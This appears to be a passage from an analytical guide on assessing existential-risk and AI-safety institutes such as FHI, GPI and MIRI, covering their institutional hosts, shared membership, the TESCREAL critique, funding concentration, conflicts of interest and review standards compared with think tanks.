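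The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) tried harder than FHI to fit in. It opened at Oxford in 2018 to study how people can do the most good, with Hilary Greaves as founding director. It worked through established disciplines (philosophy, economics and psychology) and ran 20 academic workshops. Economists who spent time there before their doctorates went on to places such as Stanford, MIT and the London School of Economics. A later director, Vivalt, wrote in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she was taking leave from the University of Toronto to do the job, and a director with a post to return to can more easily disagree with a host or a donor.

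In his 2025 book, Ough could still point to the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) as the institute that had survived under the philosophy faculty, but it closed at the end of that July. GPI's farewell page lists its papers at length but gives no reason for the closure, and neither side seems to have published one. GPI was much more conventional than the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) but lasted only seven years, which weakens the theory that FHI closed simply because it was eccentric. It doesn't refute the theory, because the two may have closed for different reasons.

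GPI's legal position was also complicated. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, funded its running costs through the university and a charity called Effective Ventures Foundation, so anyone asking who controlled GPI would have had to look at both.

Allan Dafoe set up GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, inside FHI in 2017, and it became FHI's largest team. In 2021 it chose to leave and become an independent organisation. FHI says the team wanted to escape the restrictions that the faculty's administrators imposed, which is credible because a hiring freeze was in force when it left. FHI's senior staff also considered leaving, but stayed because they valued their connection with Oxford. Bostrom later told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

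MIRI, an independent nonprofit, never had a host university, so it could hire whomever it liked. Its founder, Yudkowsky, left school early and taught himself, and a university panel would probably not have given him a research post. Sandberg complains that Oxford made it impossible for FHI to hire people from outside the conventional academic career. MIRI could also switch from hastening smarter-than-human AI to warning against it without a faculty's permission. A university centre with a fixed programme might have found it hard to admit such a large mistake.

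The drawback is that nobody outside MIRI had to approve either the original aim or the new one. An independent institute's board can challenge its founder, but the founder often helps choose the board. A reader should check whether any trustee has publicly disagreed with the institute's main claims.

MIRI has lasted longer than either of the Oxford institutes, but this is weak evidence that independence is safer, because independent institutes that failed in their first few years are easy to forget. Universities also close research centres of every kind. In February 2026, University College London announced that it would disband its Institute of Advanced Studies, an arts and humanities centre, because it was not financially sustainable, according to Times Higher Education's *UCL axes ‘utopian’ Institute of Advanced Studies* (2026).

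A university host offers an institute a famous name, doctoral students, colleagues in other subjects and, sometimes, a say for outsiders in who gets hired. FHI used all of these. Its doctoral scholars came from law, engineering, medicine and zoology, and its staff gave evidence to Parliament. In exchange, it accepted slow decisions, university pay scales and the university's power to end the arrangement. An independent institute gives up most of these benefits and avoids most of these constraints, but it depends on donors instead of a university.

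Of these benefits, the Oxford name is the easiest to overrate. Oxford did not vouch for the conclusions of each FHI report. It influenced quality mainly indirectly, through the panels and the expectation of ordinary academic papers, and that influence weakened as the institute became richer. An Oxford address on an FHI report from 2019 is therefore weaker evidence of outside scrutiny than the same address on a paper from 2007.

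### The same people in different institutes

Many founders of these formally separate institutes knew each other beforehand. In the 1990s Bostrom, Sandberg, Drexler and Yudkowsky all belonged to the Extropians, an online group of transhumanists who hoped technology would let people escape ageing and decay. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. He later hired Sandberg and Drexler.

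FHI then helped create two more movements. In November 2006 it started a group blog, *Overcoming Bias*. LessWrong grew out of that blog and became the main forum of the rationalists, who try to reason more accurately and worry a great deal about AI. In 2009 Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, founded a charity with help from William MacAskill, who later worked at GPI. Their partnership was one of the beginnings of effective altruism. By 2021 FHI, GPI and the Centre for Effective Altruism shared Trajan House, a building in Oxford with a lunch room meant to get their staff to mingle.

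Critics say the result is close to a monoculture, in which different institutes repeat the same assumptions. That would make their agreement weaker evidence. Suppose an institute endorses 80% of the true claims it examines and 20% of the false ones. Its endorsement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, so a claim that began at even odds becomes 80% likely to be true. If a second, equally accurate institute judges the claim independently and also endorses it, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if the second institute took its staff and premises from the first, and would have agreed whether or not the claim was true, its endorsement adds nothing and the probability stays at 80%. Real institutes fall somewhere between these two cases.

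Shared premises also influence which questions people ask. Carla Cremer, a former FHI research scholar, told Ough that a good part of FHI's research was of low quality and perhaps even harmful. She objects to sorting existential risks into categories such as AI and pandemics, and would rather study the institutions that raise overall risk. Ough gives the example of a pandemic that starts on a factory farm. People in the field often propose better protective equipment, whereas someone following Cremer's approach would ask why societies permit farms that breed diseases. FHI usually answered that work on such underlying causes is legitimate but unlikely to produce quick results, especially from a small institute. That may be true, but a group of like-minded people would seldom question such a judgement.

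There is good evidence against the stronger form of the charge. In 2010 Bostrom, Sandberg and Milan Ćirković described an "anthropic shadow", a bias that makes people underestimate some catastrophes because nobody survives the worst ones to record them. In 2024 GPI issued *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a working paper by Teruji Thomas, one of its own philosophers. David Thorstad, also at GPI, published *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* and a paper disputing that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. Even inside FHI, Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed that advanced AI might take the form of many specialised services, whereas Bostrom's book had concentrated on a single powerful agent.

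The charge also fits CSER less well than it fits FHI or MIRI. Two of CSER's three founders were already established professors, Rees in astronomy and Price in philosophy.

Researchers with common roots have attacked each other's arguments, sometimes while working at the institutes most committed to those arguments. They have less often questioned whether extinction deserves priority or whether advanced technology is the main source of danger. When two of these institutes agree, a reader should check whether they relied on separate evidence, and count them as one source if both cite the same Bostrom paper.

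### The TESCREAL critique

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who once supported longtermism, take the argument about roots much further. Their acronym TESCREAL covers seven movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation that machines cleverer than people will abruptly transform the world), cosmism (the hope of spreading intelligence through the universe), rationalism, effective altruism, and longtermism. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page introducing their 2024 paper, Gebru's research institute, DAIR, asks how artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, became such a dominant goal.

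Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the goal of building AGI come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build it. They say the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders avoid accountability. They want researchers to give up on AGI and instead build systems for defined tasks, which people can test for safety.

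Part of the historical argument is well supported. The same people moved between several of the seven movements, and transhumanists want to improve human beings, as eugenicists did. FHI's list of key papers includes a 2014 study by Carl Shulman and Bostrom on selecting embryos for cognitive ability. Whether that counts as eugenics depends on the definition. The historical movement is notorious for forced sterilisation by governments, while Shulman and Bostrom were writing about a technique that parents might use. Critics reply that ranking people by intelligence does harm even when nobody is coerced.

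The step from origins to present conduct is weaker. A doctrine's origins can't show that it is false, or that everyone who now holds it shares the founders' prejudices. Someone could worry about engineered pandemics without having heard of the Extropians. The acronym TESCREAL also groups people who want AGI as soon as possible with MIRI, whose staff expect it to kill everyone. MIRI is closer to Gebru and Torres than to the AI companies on what to build now, though for different reasons.

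The critique is reasonable when applied to Bostrom's "crunches", since few people outside transhumanism would assume that failing to become posthuman is a catastrophe. A paper about pandemic deaths doesn't rely on that assumption.

Other critics have been less careful. Biopolitical Times' *End of the Future of Humanity* calls FHI's interests an "interlocking bouquet of pernicious ideologies". It also cites Sandberg's report for the claim that FHI's goal was "to pursue the big questions in a transdisciplinary way", but Sandberg used those words to describe other institutes, which promise such work and rarely do it.

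The critics are also connected to one another. Torres co-wrote the history that divides the field into three waves, co-wrote the TESCREAL paper, and found the email that led to Bostrom's suspension. Readers should discount agreement among those sources as much as agreement among the institutes.

### Bostrom's email

In 1996 Bostrom, then 23, wrote to the Extropians' mailing list that black people were less intelligent than white people. He offered the sentence as an example of a blunt style he liked, and added that he thought it was true. He used a racial slur to describe how most people would hear it. By his own account he apologised within 24 hours. In January 2023, after learning that Torres was likely to publish the email, he published it himself with a new apology. *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*, in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, quotes the new apology: "I completely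 repudiate this disgusting email."

Bostrom's apology started a second argument. In it, he called it deeply unfair that unequal access to education, nutrients and health care leads to unequal outcomes, including sometimes in cognitive capacity. He wrote that it was outside his expertise to say whether genes also contribute to differences between groups, and he denied supporting eugenics "as the term is commonly understood". Some academics found these answers evasive, according to *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher*, a Guardian report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his words as "recklessly flawed and reprehensible". A former member of FHI told Ough that the apology was insensitive.

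Others defended him. In *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's apology*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a black Nigerian living in Britain wrote that the affair had slightly raised his opinion of Bostrom, who had not pretended that his views were more acceptable than they were. Oxford's investigation ended in August 2023. According to the extract that Bostrom (2023) added below his apology, the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed the apology was sincere.

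Torres and other critics treat the email as evidence that racism and eugenics lie behind longtermism. It is direct evidence of what one founder wrote at 23, on a list that included several later colleagues, but much weaker evidence about a movement that thousands of people joined more than a decade later. Bostrom's beliefs in 1996 don't affect whether FHI's calculations about asteroids or pandemics are correct. But work on enhancing intelligence, including his, can rest on the author's assumptions about which people are better, so a reader has good reason to check its premises one by one.

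## Tracing who pays and what that can show

An institute without a host university depends on its donors, and most university centres also need outside money. Readers can usually identify the donors, though seldom from a single document. Deciding what the funding shows about an institute's work is harder.

### Where to look

Funding is often easier to trace from the funder than from the institute. Coefficient Giving keeps a public database of its grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Jaan Tallinn gives much of his money, announces its recommendations after each round. Volunteers have gathered records like these into portals such as OpenBook.

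In the United States, most nonprofits must file a public tax return, Form 990, each year. It lists the organisation's income, the salaries of its best-paid staff and the grants it made. A public charity can withhold its donors' names, but a private foundation has to list every grant it pays. A reader who suspects that a foundation supports an institute can search the foundation's return for the institute's name. In England and Wales, the Charity Commission publishes charities' accounts. The Federal Election Commission keeps records of American political donations.

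University centres rarely publish their own accounts, so the reader has to piece together their income from annual reports, funders' announcements and the acknowledgements in papers. These sources may name only an intermediary, such as the charity that handled some of GPI's funding. A useful record of each sum includes which years it covered, whether the institute could spend it freely, and whether the institute spent it.

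### FHI's income

These details change the picture of FHI considerably. Sandberg lists the main sums:

| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3m |
| Martin School, technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2m |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9m |
| Private donors | before 2016 | £0.76m |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6m |
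| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3m |

The first four rows total £4.16m, of which 60% came from the Martin School, 22% from Amlin and 18% from the private donors. Sandberg rounds these shares to 60%, 20% and 20% and presents them as the split of FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016.

They can't account for all the funding. The EU paid for the enhancement project, and FHI researchers received $1.8m (about £1.2m at that year's exchange rate) in the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants in 2015. Adding the 2015 grants alone would cut the Martin School's share to about 47%. Sandberg may have meant only core funding, or he may have counted money when it arrived rather than when a funder awarded it.

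Open Philanthropy's two grants came to £14.9m, about three and a half times the £4.16m. But FHI left much of the 2018 grant unspent, so adding up the awards overstates how much of FHI's work Open Philanthropy paid for.

The dates of the grants matter even more. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, three years before Open Philanthropy's first major grant to FHI, although critics often treat the institute's warnings about AI as the product of effective altruist money. While he was writing the book, FHI's main funders were the Martin School, Amlin and a few individuals. The larger donations came after the book, so its conclusion attracted the money. The money may still do harm, because a donor who funds people who already agree with him increases the number who can afford to work on that view full time, even though he changes nobody's mind.

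FHI's staff complained of a different distortion, which came from having too little unrestricted money in the early years. Sandberg quotes a comment from the time that "we have to chase academic funding pots", which meant doing some work they thought less relevant. Amlin's money was also tied to a particular subject. Insurers all relied on the same few models of catastrophe risk, and the company wanted to know whether this could endanger the whole industry. The collaboration produced a scoring system for such risks in 2015. Sandberg calls the work useful but not a natural fit, and FHI later handed it on. The question was unflattering to insurers, so Amlin seems to have influenced what FHI studied without buying a convenient answer.

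Sandberg contrasts this with Open Philanthropy's support, which was unrestricted and came from a foundation "aligned with FHI's mission". Unrestricted money gives researchers more freedom, but donors who pick an institute because it already shares their priorities have less need to attach conditions.

### One funder's share of the field

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture, has spent years mapping the organisations that warn about catastrophe from AI. Her October 2026 map, "Nearly $3 Billion", lists amounts of $2,034m, $486.2m, $216m, $112.4m and $30m. These total $2,878.6m, and the largest is 71% of that.

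Economists measure concentration by squaring each share and adding up the squares, a sum called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. A single funder would give 1, and five equal funders would give 0.2. Here the sum is

0.707² + 0.169² + 0.075² + 0.039² + 0.010² ≈ 0.54.

By this measure, the field is more concentrated than if it had only two equal funders, which would give 0.5. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when the measure is above 0.18.

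The dollar total is less reliable than it looks because it mixes past grants, transfers and projections. A past grant has reached an institute. A transfer may only move money from a donor into a fund, so anyone who also counts the fund's own grants will count the same dollars twice. This double counting could happen with Lightcone Commons, a grant programme that Oliver Habryka announced in 2026. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, its first money comes from Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and an existing fund, among others, so the new programme does not mean there is a new donor. A projection is money that nobody has given yet, so it can't have influenced a paper that is already published.

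Even if half of the largest amount were counted by mistake, funding would still be concentrated, with the largest funder's share at 55% and the index at 0.38. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving, still under its old name, published a post in which it acknowledged that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked other donors to correct its blind spots.

Other totals measure different things. Techdirt's *2023*, a review of that year's debate about AI, put effective altruist funding of the field at half a billion dollars since 2014. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, a Fortune report (Roytburg, 2025), gave Weiss-Blatt's figure as more than $1 billion by November 2025. That figure counted money donors had already put in, so the rise to nearly $3 billion eleven months later does not show that spending tripled.

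The biggest figures come from the Bull Moose Project, an American conservative group. It says a network of "doomers" centred on Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion and has another $37.8 billion in public pledges, according to a New York Post story quoted in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*.

The second number has a traceable origin. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published in March 2026, took a Forbes estimate that each founder owned about 1.8% of a company worth $380 billion. It put each pledge at roughly $5.4 billion and multiplied by seven to get $37.8 billion. Without the rounding, the sum is

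7 × 0.8 × 0.018 × $380bn ≈ $38.3bn.

The Bull Moose Project's figure exactly matches the rounded estimate, so it is probably a copy of that estimate or of the same calculation. The founders have not promised the money to AI safety and could spend all of it on malaria.

The $5.9 billion figure has a similar problem. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, according to Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy. But that total covers every cause they support, including global health, so the $5.9 billion attributed to warnings about AI probably includes some global health spending.

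Even careful people disagree about what to count in a funding total. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, an online reference page, reports that Open Philanthropy put its 2024 commitments to technical AI safety research at about $50 million, while outside analysts using a broader definition got $63.6 million, about 27% more.

### How donors can affect research

Donors can change what a field produces without asking anyone to change what they write, most simply by choosing which topics to fund. In 2024 Good Ventures decided to leave a few areas that made up less than 5% of its yearly grants. Open Philanthropy's staff had been interested in funding research on whether AI systems could deserve moral concern, but Good Ventures did not plan to pay for it. In October 2025 Good Ventures became open to the subject again. A researcher in that area could have lost access to the field's main donor and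 regained it within a year and a half, regardless of the quality of her work.

Hiring has a similar effect. Transformer points out that many of the organisations that monitor companies like Anthropic employ people who share a worldview with Anthropic's staff. If Anthropic's staff give billions to these organisations, that worldview will spread further, even if everyone involved is sincere.

Self-censorship is the hardest to detect because it leaves no record. Beard and Torres suggest that scholars kept quiet for fear of driving money away, which is plausible but unproven. GPI published papers that undercut its funders' priorities, so researchers there could resist the pressure. To measure self-censorship, someone would have to survey researchers anonymously or compare what they write before and after they get permanent jobs.

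Topic choice and hiring distort the collection of papers more than they distort any single paper. A reader can judge one argument about AI on its merits, whoever paid for it, but judging the evidence by counting papers is much riskier. If there are a hundred papers warning about AI and five skeptical ones, the ratio may mostly reflect how many people are paid to do each kind of work. Currie's point about silence also applies to an abundance of papers, which is weak evidence if funding would have produced them whether or not the danger was real.

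Relying on a few donors is also a practical risk. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its foundation's Future Fund had promised grants to many effective altruist organisations. Some had budgeted for money that never came, and some had to return grants they had already received. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was later convicted of fraud. His crimes are a good reason to ask how institutes vet their donors, but they have no bearing on whether a pandemic model he paid for is correct.

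### What drug trials suggest

Nobody seems to have measured how funding affects the conclusions of existential risk research. The best parallel is medicine, where reviewers can compare many studies of similar questions. Lundh and colleagues did this in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review for Cochrane, the network that pools medical evidence. They combined 75 papers comparing company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The company-funded studies reported favourable effectiveness results 1.27 times as often and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often.

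The company-funded studies were no worse on most of the usual checks, and they were better at blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets the treatment), so poor technique did not explain the difference. But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. A sponsor can also influence the outcome earlier, for example by comparing a new drug with a poor dose of the old one. So a study can pass the standard checks and still be biased towards its sponsor.

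A rough model shows how much weight such a study should lose. Suppose that half of all drugs work, and that independent studies favour 80% of those that work and 20% of the rest. As in the earlier sum about institutes' endorsements, a favourable result then makes it 80% likely that a drug works. Now suppose that sponsorship turns a quarter of the unfavourable results into favourable ones. Company-funded studies would then favour 85% of the drugs that work and 40% of those that don't. They would produce favourable results 62.5% of the time instead of 50%, or 1.25 times as often, which is close to what the Cochrane review found. A favourable result would now raise the chance to

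0.85 ÷ (0.85 + 0.40) = 68%.

In this model the sponsored study is weaker evidence, but a reader would be as wrong to ignore it completely as to take it at face value. The model may also understate the study's value, because it attributes the whole difference to bias, and companies may simply choose more promising drugs to test.

Industry funding of drug trials is only a loose parallel for the funding of existential risk research. A drug company profits when its drug looks good, whereas the Martin School earned nothing from a forecast of human extinction. Donors usually want to be right about a cause they have adopted, and it is unclear whether that biases research more or less than profit does. Existential risk papers also rarely end in a measurement, which leaves researchers more room for judgement than they would have in a drug trial.

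Funding should probably count most when a paper's conclusion depends on the author's own sense of how likely a disaster is. The reader then has to trust the author, so the author's incentives become part of the evidence. If a paper sets out its data and its steps, a reader can check them and largely forget who paid. In both cases the funder is a reason to check the claim, but a reader needs to find something wrong with the claim itself to reject it, such as a false premise, missing data or a conclusion stronger than the results.

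### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that Americans' distrust of AI was not organic. He blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires and cited Weiss-Blatt's research. As evidence that their money had influenced public opinion, he pointed to a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

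The charge is mostly right about funding, since a few donors pay for a large share of the field. But the poll can't show that they changed public opinion, because China and the United States also differ in their press, politics and recent economic growth. Sacks would need at least to show that American opinion shifted when and where the donors spent. Roytburg quotes Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism and argues that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than the extinction that the billionaires talk about. If he is right, the supposed propaganda hasn't worked very well. But Adelstein supports the movement, and the article cites no survey to back his claim.

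Weiss-Blatt and Adelstein disagree about whether the field is a "top down" movement or something "more fragmented and less sinister". The facts partly support both descriptions. Weiss-Blatt's map includes hundreds of separate groups, and a shared vocabulary does not prove that they coordinate. But they would not need to coordinate if the same few donors had chosen many of them.

Open Philanthropy replied that AI had enormous potential but also posed "some unprecedented risks", a view it said leaders across the political spectrum shared. It described its grants as support for "thoughtful nonpartisan work". This reply addresses the accusation of hostility to technology better than the one about concentration. Adelstein makes the stronger logical point that some wealthy people taking a risk seriously "isn't an argument against it". Their concern isn't evidence for the risk either, and an institute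 that advertises its famous backers encourages people to treat such support as evidence.

A newer accusation concerns a United Nations scientific panel on AI. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, an investigation for Byline Times, Ahmed (2026) reports that the supposedly independent panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it assessed. According to the headline, the UN has acknowledged conflicts of interest.

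Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* makes a more limited complaint. The panel names its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave. The article argues that naming donors is different from managing their influence. It adds that money is not always the main threat to independence. On the UN's climate panel, the more serious problem is that governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

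Ties like these justify looking closely at what the panel wrote about the companies, but they don't show which way it leaned. An accusation of bias that would fit any report doesn't help readers. Someone who suspects bias should be able to say what a biased report would look like, for example one that plays down OpenAI's safety failures, and then check whether this report fits that description.

### Donors with stakes in AI companies

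According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Tallinn, a co-founder of CSER and the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round, worth $124 million, in May 2021 and sits on its board as an observer. The article also identifies him as the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies. An Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and has advised on how it calculates the ratings. SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy.

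The article concedes that three downgrades suggest the ratings are not simply friendly, but argues that "the arrangement is the problem, not the output". That is a reasonable rule for institutions, since nobody can recheck every rating and disclosure takes little effort. A reader looking at a single rating can do better by checking whether someone else, applying SaferAI's published criteria to Anthropic and its rivals, would rank them in the same order.

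It also helps to work out what the donor would gain. An Anthropic shareholder would benefit from a lenient rating of the company and might benefit from regulations that its competitors would struggle to meet, but not from a halt to AI development. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training the most powerful systems, which was against Tallinn's financial interest. His investment is therefore a poor explanation for the call, though that doesn't make the call right.

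Moskovitz and Tuna also have a stake in Anthropic. Longterm Wiki reports that in 2025 they moved about $500 million of their shares in the company into a nonprofit vehicle. They can no longer use those shares for themselves, but the nonprofit will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires grantmakers to disclose relatives, partners, close friends and former employers who might benefit from a grant, and to update the list at least once a year. The legal team can then bring in an independent reviewer or remove the grantmaker from the case. Staff may not trade shares on a restricted list. These rules are serious and suit a field where, according to the policy, many staff have close personal ties to organisations that benefit from the grants. Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, now works at Anthropic and is married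 to its president. But the policy applies to the team and does not limit what the donors own.

In October 2026 Coefficient went further by making it standard practice to donate any equity it receives from investments in AI and biosecurity companies, so that by default neither it nor Good Ventures keeps a financial interest in them. The shares will go to the Against Malaria Foundation, whose *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) gives the purpose as keeping Coefficient's work on AI policy credibly independent. Donating the equity removes a financial motive, which is better than disclosing it. The practice applies only to equity received from then on, so it would not by itself dispose of the older Anthropic stake.

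Institutes can also protect themselves from funders' influence. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Epoch AI, which tracks AI's progress, does accept money from large AI companies. As of March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from AI companies' employees. GiveWell, a charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, lets Coefficient and Good Ventures cover at most 20% of its operating expenses, according to GiveWell (2017). Most existential risk institutes could not adopt that limit without replacing most of their income.

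Such policies will matter more after Anthropic's stock market listing in autumn 2026. The company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, on top of its founders' pledges, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projected that new AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public.

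Stan (2026) concludes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on their share prices. If the companies lost most of their value, some of the money for checking on them would disappear. Her example is Redwood Research, which has a $36 million grant from Coefficient and was one of the two groups that OpenAI brought in after its agents breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

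Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are already heavily exposed to such a crash. One of the people he consulted replied that this might not matter, because safety funding would be worth much less if AI had stalled. That is true only if disappointing technology causes the crash. A government could instead ruin one AI company while another kept building.

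Another, less obvious bias arises when donors both own AI shares and fear AI. They have two reasons to believe that AI will become extremely powerful, since the value of their shares and the worth of their grants both depend on it. An institute that concluded AI was overrated would be telling these donors that they had picked the wrong investment and the wrong cause. When a donor owns AI shares, forecasts of rapid progress therefore deserve at least as much checking as warnings of danger.

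### Money on the other side

Opponents of AI regulation have wealthy backers too. Leading the Future, a political fund, began in 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that its purpose was to discourage regulation. Its donors own or finance companies that regulation would restrict, so their interest is more direct than any the Martin School had in FHI's conclusions. Sacks, who accused the other side of spreading propaganda, ran a venture capital firm.

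Some of the political money on the AI safety side comes from industry. Anthropic has given $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety laws, and its employees have donated to some of the same candidates. By October 2026, safety groups had become a major source of election money, as *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported. This money pays for advertisements and campaign staff, so adding it to research grants to get one figure for "AI safety money" would show little about either.

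Readers can't test a claim by assuming that the two sides' funding cancels out, or by believing whichever side has less money. If Leading the Future argues that a bill would drive start-ups out of California, its donors' interests are a reason to ask for the evidence, but they don't make the institutes that support the bill any more reliable.

The same rule applies to the reporting. Hashim and Irwin wrote in Transformer that Leading the Future was "in dire straits" and had reported no new donations in the previous quarter. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving. Transformer disclosed this in its article on Anthropic's wealth, which also quoted a campaigner who accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A reader who still distrusts Transformer's account of an opponent's finances can look up the donations in the FEC's records.

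## Comparing its rules with those of universities and think tanks

An institute's own rules affect what it publishes more directly than its donors do, since donors seldom edit papers. These rules cover who checks a manuscript, who can stop it, and what happens to a researcher who displeases their boss. Universities and think tanks have had longer to work out such rules. But think tanks vary a great deal, so it helps to know which kind an institute resembles before holding it to a think tank's standards.

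### Three kinds of think tank

The usual classification, from Weaver's *The changing world of think tanks* (1989), divides think tanks into "universities without students", contract researchers and advocacy tanks. Universities without students rely on academics, get most of their money from private sources and mainly produce book-length studies, according to Brookings' *The Fifth Estate* (2016). Contract researchers answer questions for a paying client, usually the government. Advocacy tanks organise their research to support an ideology or a party. ICAS (2016), a Washington institute that studies US-China relations, gives Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment as examples of universities without students, RAND as a contract researcher, and the Heritage Foundation and the Center for American Progress as advocacy tanks.

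Weaver saw tensions within each model and warned that mixing them is difficult, but most institutes that study existential risk do mix them. GPI was the closest to a university without students, though it was part of a real university. FHI aimed for the same model but in its early years did contract research for the EU and the insurer Amlin. CSER now teaches a master's degree and is becoming something like an ordinary department. METR works like a contract researcher, since it examines particular companies' models using those companies' data, but it does not charge them. FLI and the Center for AI Safety fund or carry out research and also campaign. MIRI began with research and now puts much of its effort into persuading governments and the public.

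Labeling a whole institute as a research or advocacy group can mislead, because one institute may do both. FLI's 2015 grants paid for academic research on AI safety, while its 2023 call for a pause was advocacy. A reader should judge documents from those two activities by different standards.

### RAND's standards

RAND first issued quality standards in 1997 and last revised them in 2022. The current version, *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis*, has six headings: engagement, inclusion, relevance, rigour, transparency and legitimacy. Transparency is the most useful to an outsider because it is the easiest to check. Under this heading, research teams should report their purpose, scope, sources of support, assumptions, data, methods, results and limitations as clearly and fully as they can. The Snowmass workshop on asteroids would have failed this test, whatever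 the quality of its reasoning, because it never published its report.

Under the other headings of RAND's standards, researchers must portray rival views accurately and weigh them by the evidence, avoid conflicts of interest, and make only recommendations that follow from their findings. RAND applies the standards at the start of a project, during it, and when the finished product goes to reviewers. Journal reviewers usually see a study only at the end, when it is too late to fix a bad design.

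RAND's standards list "compelling" and "authoritative" beside "replicable" under rigour, though a report can be both compelling and wrong. They also don't specify who picks the reviewers or whether reviewers can refuse a report. RAND's *Research Integrity* describes the quality-assurance process as "robust and exacting", but most organisations would describe their own that way. The model procedure from On Think Tanks, a site about how think tanks work, is more specific. Under it, review should be mandatory and written, and the think tank should settle in advance which products need review, who appoints the reviewers and what criteria they apply. One suggested criterion, whether the product matches what the contract or grant required, protects the client but does little to help a reader judge whether the conclusion is true.

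The table compares typical arrangements. Individual organisations depart from them in every column.

| | University departments | Policy think tanks | Institutes in this field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | A panel of academics, often with a member from outside | Managers, who may want policy experience more than publications | Usually the director and colleagues; FHI's early panels had outside members |
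| Job security | Permanent posts for a minority, fixed terms for most junior staff | Depends on managers and the next contract or grant | Mostly fixed terms, or posts that last as long as the grant |
| Review before publication | Journals pick anonymous specialists; working papers may get no review | The think tank picks the reviewers, at RAND under published standards | Journals for some papers, invited comments for others, nothing for many posts |
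| Who can block a result | An editor can reject it, but the author can go elsewhere | Managers, and sometimes the client | The director; for evaluators inside AI companies, partly the company |
| Disclosure of funders | Most journals ask for a statement | Varies; RAND names who paid for each published study | Varies; the funder's own records are often better |
| Advocacy | Individuals campaign, departments rarely do | From almost none to the main purpose | From almost none (GPI) to open campaigning (FLI) |

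Job security matters most when a researcher's findings upset someone powerful. In 2017 the think tank New America parted with Barry Lynn, who ran its anti-monopoly programme. Google and its former chief executive Eric Schmidt were among New America's biggest funders. According to GBH's *Who controls think tanks* (2017), New America said that Google had nothing to do with the decision and that the trouble was Lynn's working relationships with colleagues. Outsiders can't tell whether that is right. Lynn's programme became a separate think tank, the Open Markets Institute. A tenured professor who criticised a donor could also have lost friends, money and office space, but would probably have kept the job.

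Few researchers at existential risk institutes have the protection of tenure. Most junior academics don't have it either, so institute researchers are less secure than tenured professors but no less secure than postdoctoral researchers.

### Counting what GPI and FHI published

The easiest sign of outside review to look up is whether the work appeared in a journal. The closing page of the Global Priorities Institute lists its publications from 2018 to 2025. Without duplicates, and leaving aside five books, they divide as follows:

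| Type | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Journal articles, including forthcoming ones | 82 | 51% |
| Working papers | 46 | 29% |
| Book chapters | 11 | 7% |
| Technical reports | 4 | 2% |
| Encyclopedia entry and conference paper | 2 | 1% |
| No venue given | 16 | 10% |
| Total | 161 | 100% |

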